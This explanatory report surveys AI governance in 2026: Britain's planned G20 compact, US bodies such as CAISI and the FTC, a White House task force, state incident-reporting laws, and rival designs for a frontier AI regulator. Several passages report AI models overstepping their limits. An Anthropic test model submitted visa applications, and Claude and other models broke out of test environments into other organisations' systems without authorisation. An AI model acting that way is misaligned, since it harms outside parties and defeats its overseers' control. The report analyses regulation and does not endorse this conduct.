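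On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and has offered the institute's help to other countries. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) described the plan as international agreement first and dedicated domestic legislation afterwards.

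Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told the Prime Minister that these principles echo many of the committee's own, according to a transcript Byrne posted online, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The principles match the committee's on incident reports and independent checks, but they do not include a regulator and so far are not binding.

Putting the international compact first makes sense for a country that hosts few of the leading developers, since a British law alone would not reach their training runs. The history of data protection offers some support for this approach, because the EU's conditions for data transfers pushed South Korea to strengthen its data protection commission. But the EU could withhold approval for transfers, and it could check Korea's law against its own. The compact has no comparable way to put pressure on countries yet, and the country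 with the most developers is the least willing to sign. Even a successful compact would need a body in each country to carry out the checks, so Britain would still have to choose one.

The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The committee asked for a similar duty on AI developers whose models cause an incident. By convention, the government should reply to the committee's report by mid-January 2027.

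## United States: competing plans for a frontier AI regulator

Most of the companies that British MPs want to regulate are American. No federal agency in the United States licenses or inspects developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In 2026 officials intervened over several models using powers that Congress had granted for other purposes. By the autumn, politicians, law professors and the companies were promoting at least four plans for a more regular system.

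### Who acts now

The government's model testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Like its British counterpart, it tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it cannot demand a model, fine a developer or delay a release. Developers decide release by release whether to give outside testers access, and they grant it under non-disclosure agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. CAISI also started with much less money than the British institute. In 2024 Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on it.

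When officials wanted more than advice, they turned to export controls. In June 2026 the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal. OpenAI made significant changes at officials' request before releasing its Sol model. Both companies called the measures excessive for the safety problems officials had found. By early August the White House was preparing a pre-release check for the most powerful models, which might be voluntary, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026).

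Unlike CAISI, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to answer its questions. It can issue subpoenas and civil investigative demands, and order companies to supply information for general industry studies, according to work on AI regulators by the AI Now Institute, a research group. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection investigation that began that summer, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

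The FTC has long applied its power over unfair and deceptive practices to privacy policies, and it could apply the same power to AI safety promises. A company that publishes a safety commitment and breaks it may have deceived its customers. The weaknesses of the FTC's privacy enforcement would carry over, and the agency has only about 1,200 people for all its work.

President Trump announced a task force on 4 October and called it the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'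 led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. All six have other full-time jobs.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. One of the task force's purposes is to prevent overregulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in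 Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

A White House unit can do little more than coordinate. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023), a think tank's comparison of places to put an AI authority, describes such a unit as neutral ground among the departments, but one that could not regulate companies directly and would have to work through agencies. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can act directly, but he now helps lead a task force that answers to the President while the FTC investigates the companies the task force deals with. Since the Supreme Court ended removal protection at the FTC, he has little to protect him if the two roles conflict.

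Two states have given AI duties to offices that already existed. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. That office cannot issue fines, so the attorney general enforces the rules and can seek up to $1 million per violation.

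New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It creates an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which licenses banks and insurers. The department has long experience examining powerful companies, and California's emergency office has experience with disasters, but neither agency's earlier work included testing frontier models. Both states will mostly learn about events that developers choose to recognise as incidents.

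### A FINRA for AI

The national plans differ most in who would pay and what could happen to a model before its release:

| Plan | Main advocates | Who would pay | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-funded standards body | Demis Hassabis; the Treasury | AI companies | Review before release, voluntary at first |
| Separate commission | Cass Sunstein; Ro Khanna | Undecided | Emergency orders, perhaps licences |
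| Existing agencies | IBM, in 2023 | Congress | Each agency's powers in its own field |
| Standards and audits without an agency | Stavros Gadinis | A foundation, on the accounting model | None |

The industry-funded plan copies the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private non-profit body funded by the brokerage industry, and brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join it. It writes rules, most of which need the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its examiners inspect firms, and its hearing panels can fine, suspend or expel them. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. Expulsion ends a firm's brokerage business with the public, so even a large firm has reason to obey.

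Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July 2026. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Independent technical experts would sit on its board, the industry would pay for staff and computing power, and government agencies and national laboratories would help design the tests. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process was shown to work. The leaders of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan.

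Bessent had helped to develop a White House version, which would report to the SEC. In July it was with Wiles for review, and officials had not decided how to fund it, what it would test or what role the SEC would have. Officials later circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a looser accord instead. Clayton may still let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation, Daws (2026) reported in October in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Clayton chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA, from 2017 to 2020.

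The best arguments for this plan are pay and speed. Unlike the British institute, a private body can offer salaries closer to those at the companies it tests. It can start on a voluntary basis without waiting for Congress. Developers would also get one predictable review in place of export controls and private requests.

Critics object to industry funding. The Council on Foreign Relations compares the plan to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that company fees fund 65% of the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. The FDA negotiates the fees with the industry every five years and reports back on whether it met its deadlines. FINRA addresses this concern by having more public than industry governors on its board, but public governors can develop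 conflicts of interest too.

Carrigan and Poole found that fees alone are weak evidence of capture. The number of payers probably matters more. FINRA collects from more than 3,000 firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. An AI body might collect from six, so a single developer could withhold a large part of the body's budget. A levy fixed by law would remove most of that leverage but would require Congress to act.

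The Council on Foreign Relations proposes that neutral funders pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", while companies pay for shared testing tools. Companies would then help fund testing without influencing the standard for passing.

The choice of the SEC is harder to defend. It supervises FINRA because it knows securities, and it has no comparable expertise in AI. OpenAI is still private. Anthropic's filing to sell shares in October gives the SEC a say over what the company tells investors, but that is very different from judging a model's ability to design a virus. The choice of supervisor would matter because courts limit what a private regulator can do alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body that wanted to block a model would probably need a government agency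 to check its reasons first.

### A separate commission

Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who under President Obama ran the White House office that reviews regulations, wants Congress to create a new agency. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) sketches a five-member body with a chair. It could investigate, write rules, require regular reports from developers and impose civil penalties that courts could review. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein leaves open whether developers should pay for it and whether they should need licences.

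Others in Congress want a new body too. Representative Khanna, a California Democrat, supports a separate agency. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause in development until a new cabinet department exists, and John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, wants an office that could block a release, according to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*.

A commission would have binding powers from the start, whereas CAISI has to ask developers for access to their models and the FTC has to treat a safety failure as a violation of consumer law. A commission could order a developer to hand over test results and, in an emergency, to stop. Its members would also oversee only AI, and a similar focus on one field seems to have helped South Korea's privacy commission in its early cases against Google and Meta.

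The President could still fire the commission's members. Sunstein thinks Congress probably cannot make the commission independent after the *Slaughter* ruling, and suggests that a president might publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. He concedes that nobody could enforce the promise. It would have some value because breaking it would hurt the president politically, but the next president would not have made the promise.

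Critics also point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Sunstein names as a precedent. Congress created it in 1974 when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission. After 1978 it approved no construction of a new power reactor until 2012, when it approved four. The owners of two of them, in South Carolina, abandoned the project in 2017, and the other two, at Vogtle in Georgia, did not start commercial operation until 2023 and 2024. These critics argue that an agency that is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity will always ask for more studies, and that an AI commission would delay useful models in the same way.

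Regulation was only one of the reasons US reactor construction slowed. Utilities were already cancelling reactor orders in the mid-1970s as demand for electricity slowed and borrowing became expensive, which left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with fewer plants to approve. At Vogtle, licensing took about four years, while construction took more than a decade and cost over twice the original estimate. Still, Congress saw some merit in the complaint about regulation, and in 2024 it told the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

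The criticism applies mainly to licensing, where a project can't proceed until the regulator acts. Under the other powers Sunstein proposes, a developer could release a model unless the commission acted, so delay would favour the developer. He also suggests requiring the commission to weigh costs against benefits when it writes rules. However, a year's delay harms an AI developer more than a utility, so a licensing scheme would need firm deadlines.

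Any new agency would also have to settle whom it regulates. The AI Now Institute points out that a definition covering every company that develops AI internally would include Walmart. An earlier federal approach counted only models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, which excluded every model in use when the institute wrote. Court rulings would also limit the agency's power. Since 2022 an agency has needed clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic importance, and since 2024 courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The institute advises Congress to state in the founding statute that the agency has the power to interpret the law. The same rulings weaken older agencies more, because their statutes don't mention AI.

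### Making every agency an AI agency

IBM opposed a separate regulator when Congress first debated one in 2023. In *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, published in The Hill, its chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, urged Congress to make "every agency an AI agency". She argued that the railway and road safety regulators already understand trains and cars, while a new AI agency would lack that knowledge and take years to build. She proposed more money and AI experts for existing agencies, a central expert office with no regulatory power, and a national privacy or AI law.

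The argument for regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself remains a good one for cars, loans and medical devices, where the harm depends on the use. IBM had a commercial interest in this approach because it sells AI to businesses, though Montgomery denied that self-interest lay behind her position.

Opponents of the sector approach answered that year, in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, that separate decisions by separate agencies do not add up to a national policy. Incidents in 2026 strengthened their case. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents. No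 customer was using those models, so they belonged to no sector, and nobody has the job of checking a developer's test environment before an incident. Supporters of the sector approach could reply that hacking is already illegal, but prosecutors act after the damage.

### Standards and auditors without an agency

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, starts from the removal ruling. He argues that a new department, a release office and a FINRA-style body under a Treasury official would all answer to someone the President can dismiss at will, so the developers are right to want rules and to fear the regulator. (The July report said the body in the White House plan would answer to the SEC, but the objection applies either way.) Gadinis would build on what companies already do, including their published safety frameworks and the outside tests they allow.

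Gadinis thinks the missing part is a written standard and a corps of auditors who check that each developer has followed it. He argues that internal structures are not enough, citing OpenAI's nonprofit board, which failed as a check on its chief executive. According to Gadinis, California registered inspectors in September 2026, but they have no common standard to inspect against.

His model is the way international accounting standards are set. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write them, and for 25 years it worked as a club. The SEC refused to recognise its standards unless it changed. In 2001 a board of full-time members replaced it. They gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but has had no other power over it. More than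 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

Much of this resembles the White House accord of 29 September, which calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board to oversee all of this. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. It leaves open the possibility of later laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". The accord includes the auditors Gadinis wants, but not the independent board to write their standard.

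But accounting standards depend on government power. Companies follow them because securities law requires audited accounts, and the club in London reformed because the SEC could refuse to recognise its work. Private auditing has also failed badly. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 despite clean audits, Congress set up a board to inspect auditors. An AI auditor who found a dangerous flaw could report it but could not stop the release.

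Other parties could provide some of the missing enforcement. A state could require audits by law, as California already requires safety frameworks and incident reports, and insurers or large customers could refuse to deal with a company that fails one. But none of them could act within days against a model already causing harm.

### Five questions for the plans

The Council on Foreign Relations raised five problems in its analysis of the FINRA-style plan: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. The other plans face them too. Two of the analysis's three writers had been senior AI officials, one at the National Security Agency and one at the standards agency that hosts CAISI.

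A US regulator's independence depends on its distance from both the companies and the President. A taxpayer-funded commission is largely independent of the companies but much less so of the President. The governors of a private body would be one step further from the White House than commissioners, but closer to the companies that fund the body. A standards board like the one in accounting could be independent of both if it found funding that neither controls.

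Private bodies would have the most trouble with national security. An organisation with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would have to be secret. No FINRA inspection has produced information that was a national security asset. Government agencies already have cleared staff and secure systems, but if spy agencies take over the testing, the public may never learn the results. The present task force is close to that arrangement, with an intelligence chief in charge and a Pentagon official collecting incident reports. Sunstein suggests that his commission issue a public version of its first risk report alongside a classified one.

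One concern about legitimacy is that allies in Europe and Asia would hesitate to accept tests from an American body that American companies pay for. The best precedent comes from Gadinis, who describes how most of the world, though not the United States, adopted accounting standards from a board that no single country ran. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the American public to distrust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Existing agencies are better placed to cover those subjects, since the FTC and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission already handle complaints about some of them.

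Only a law can guarantee access to models. The accord provides for outside evaluators but gives the government no right to examine a model, and auditors would see only what their contracts allow. Talent is scarce under every plan, because most people who can test frontier models work for the companies that build them. The Special Competitive Studies Project considered borrowing these experts for short periods, but they might take a competitor's secrets back to their employers, and an agreement strict enough to prevent that could deter good people. It also considered a federally funded research centre that would do the analysis for several regulators, which would keep expertise close to the government but might cost just as much.

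Any agency would have trouble measuring how dangerous a model is. Models soon score near the top of the standard tests, results often come without any estimate of their uncertainty, and a developer may change a system the week after it is certified. A commission that blocked a model on such evidence would struggle to defend the order in court. Auditors who check procedures depend less on these measurements, since they ask whether a developer ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. But a developer could pass such an audit even if its tests missed the danger.
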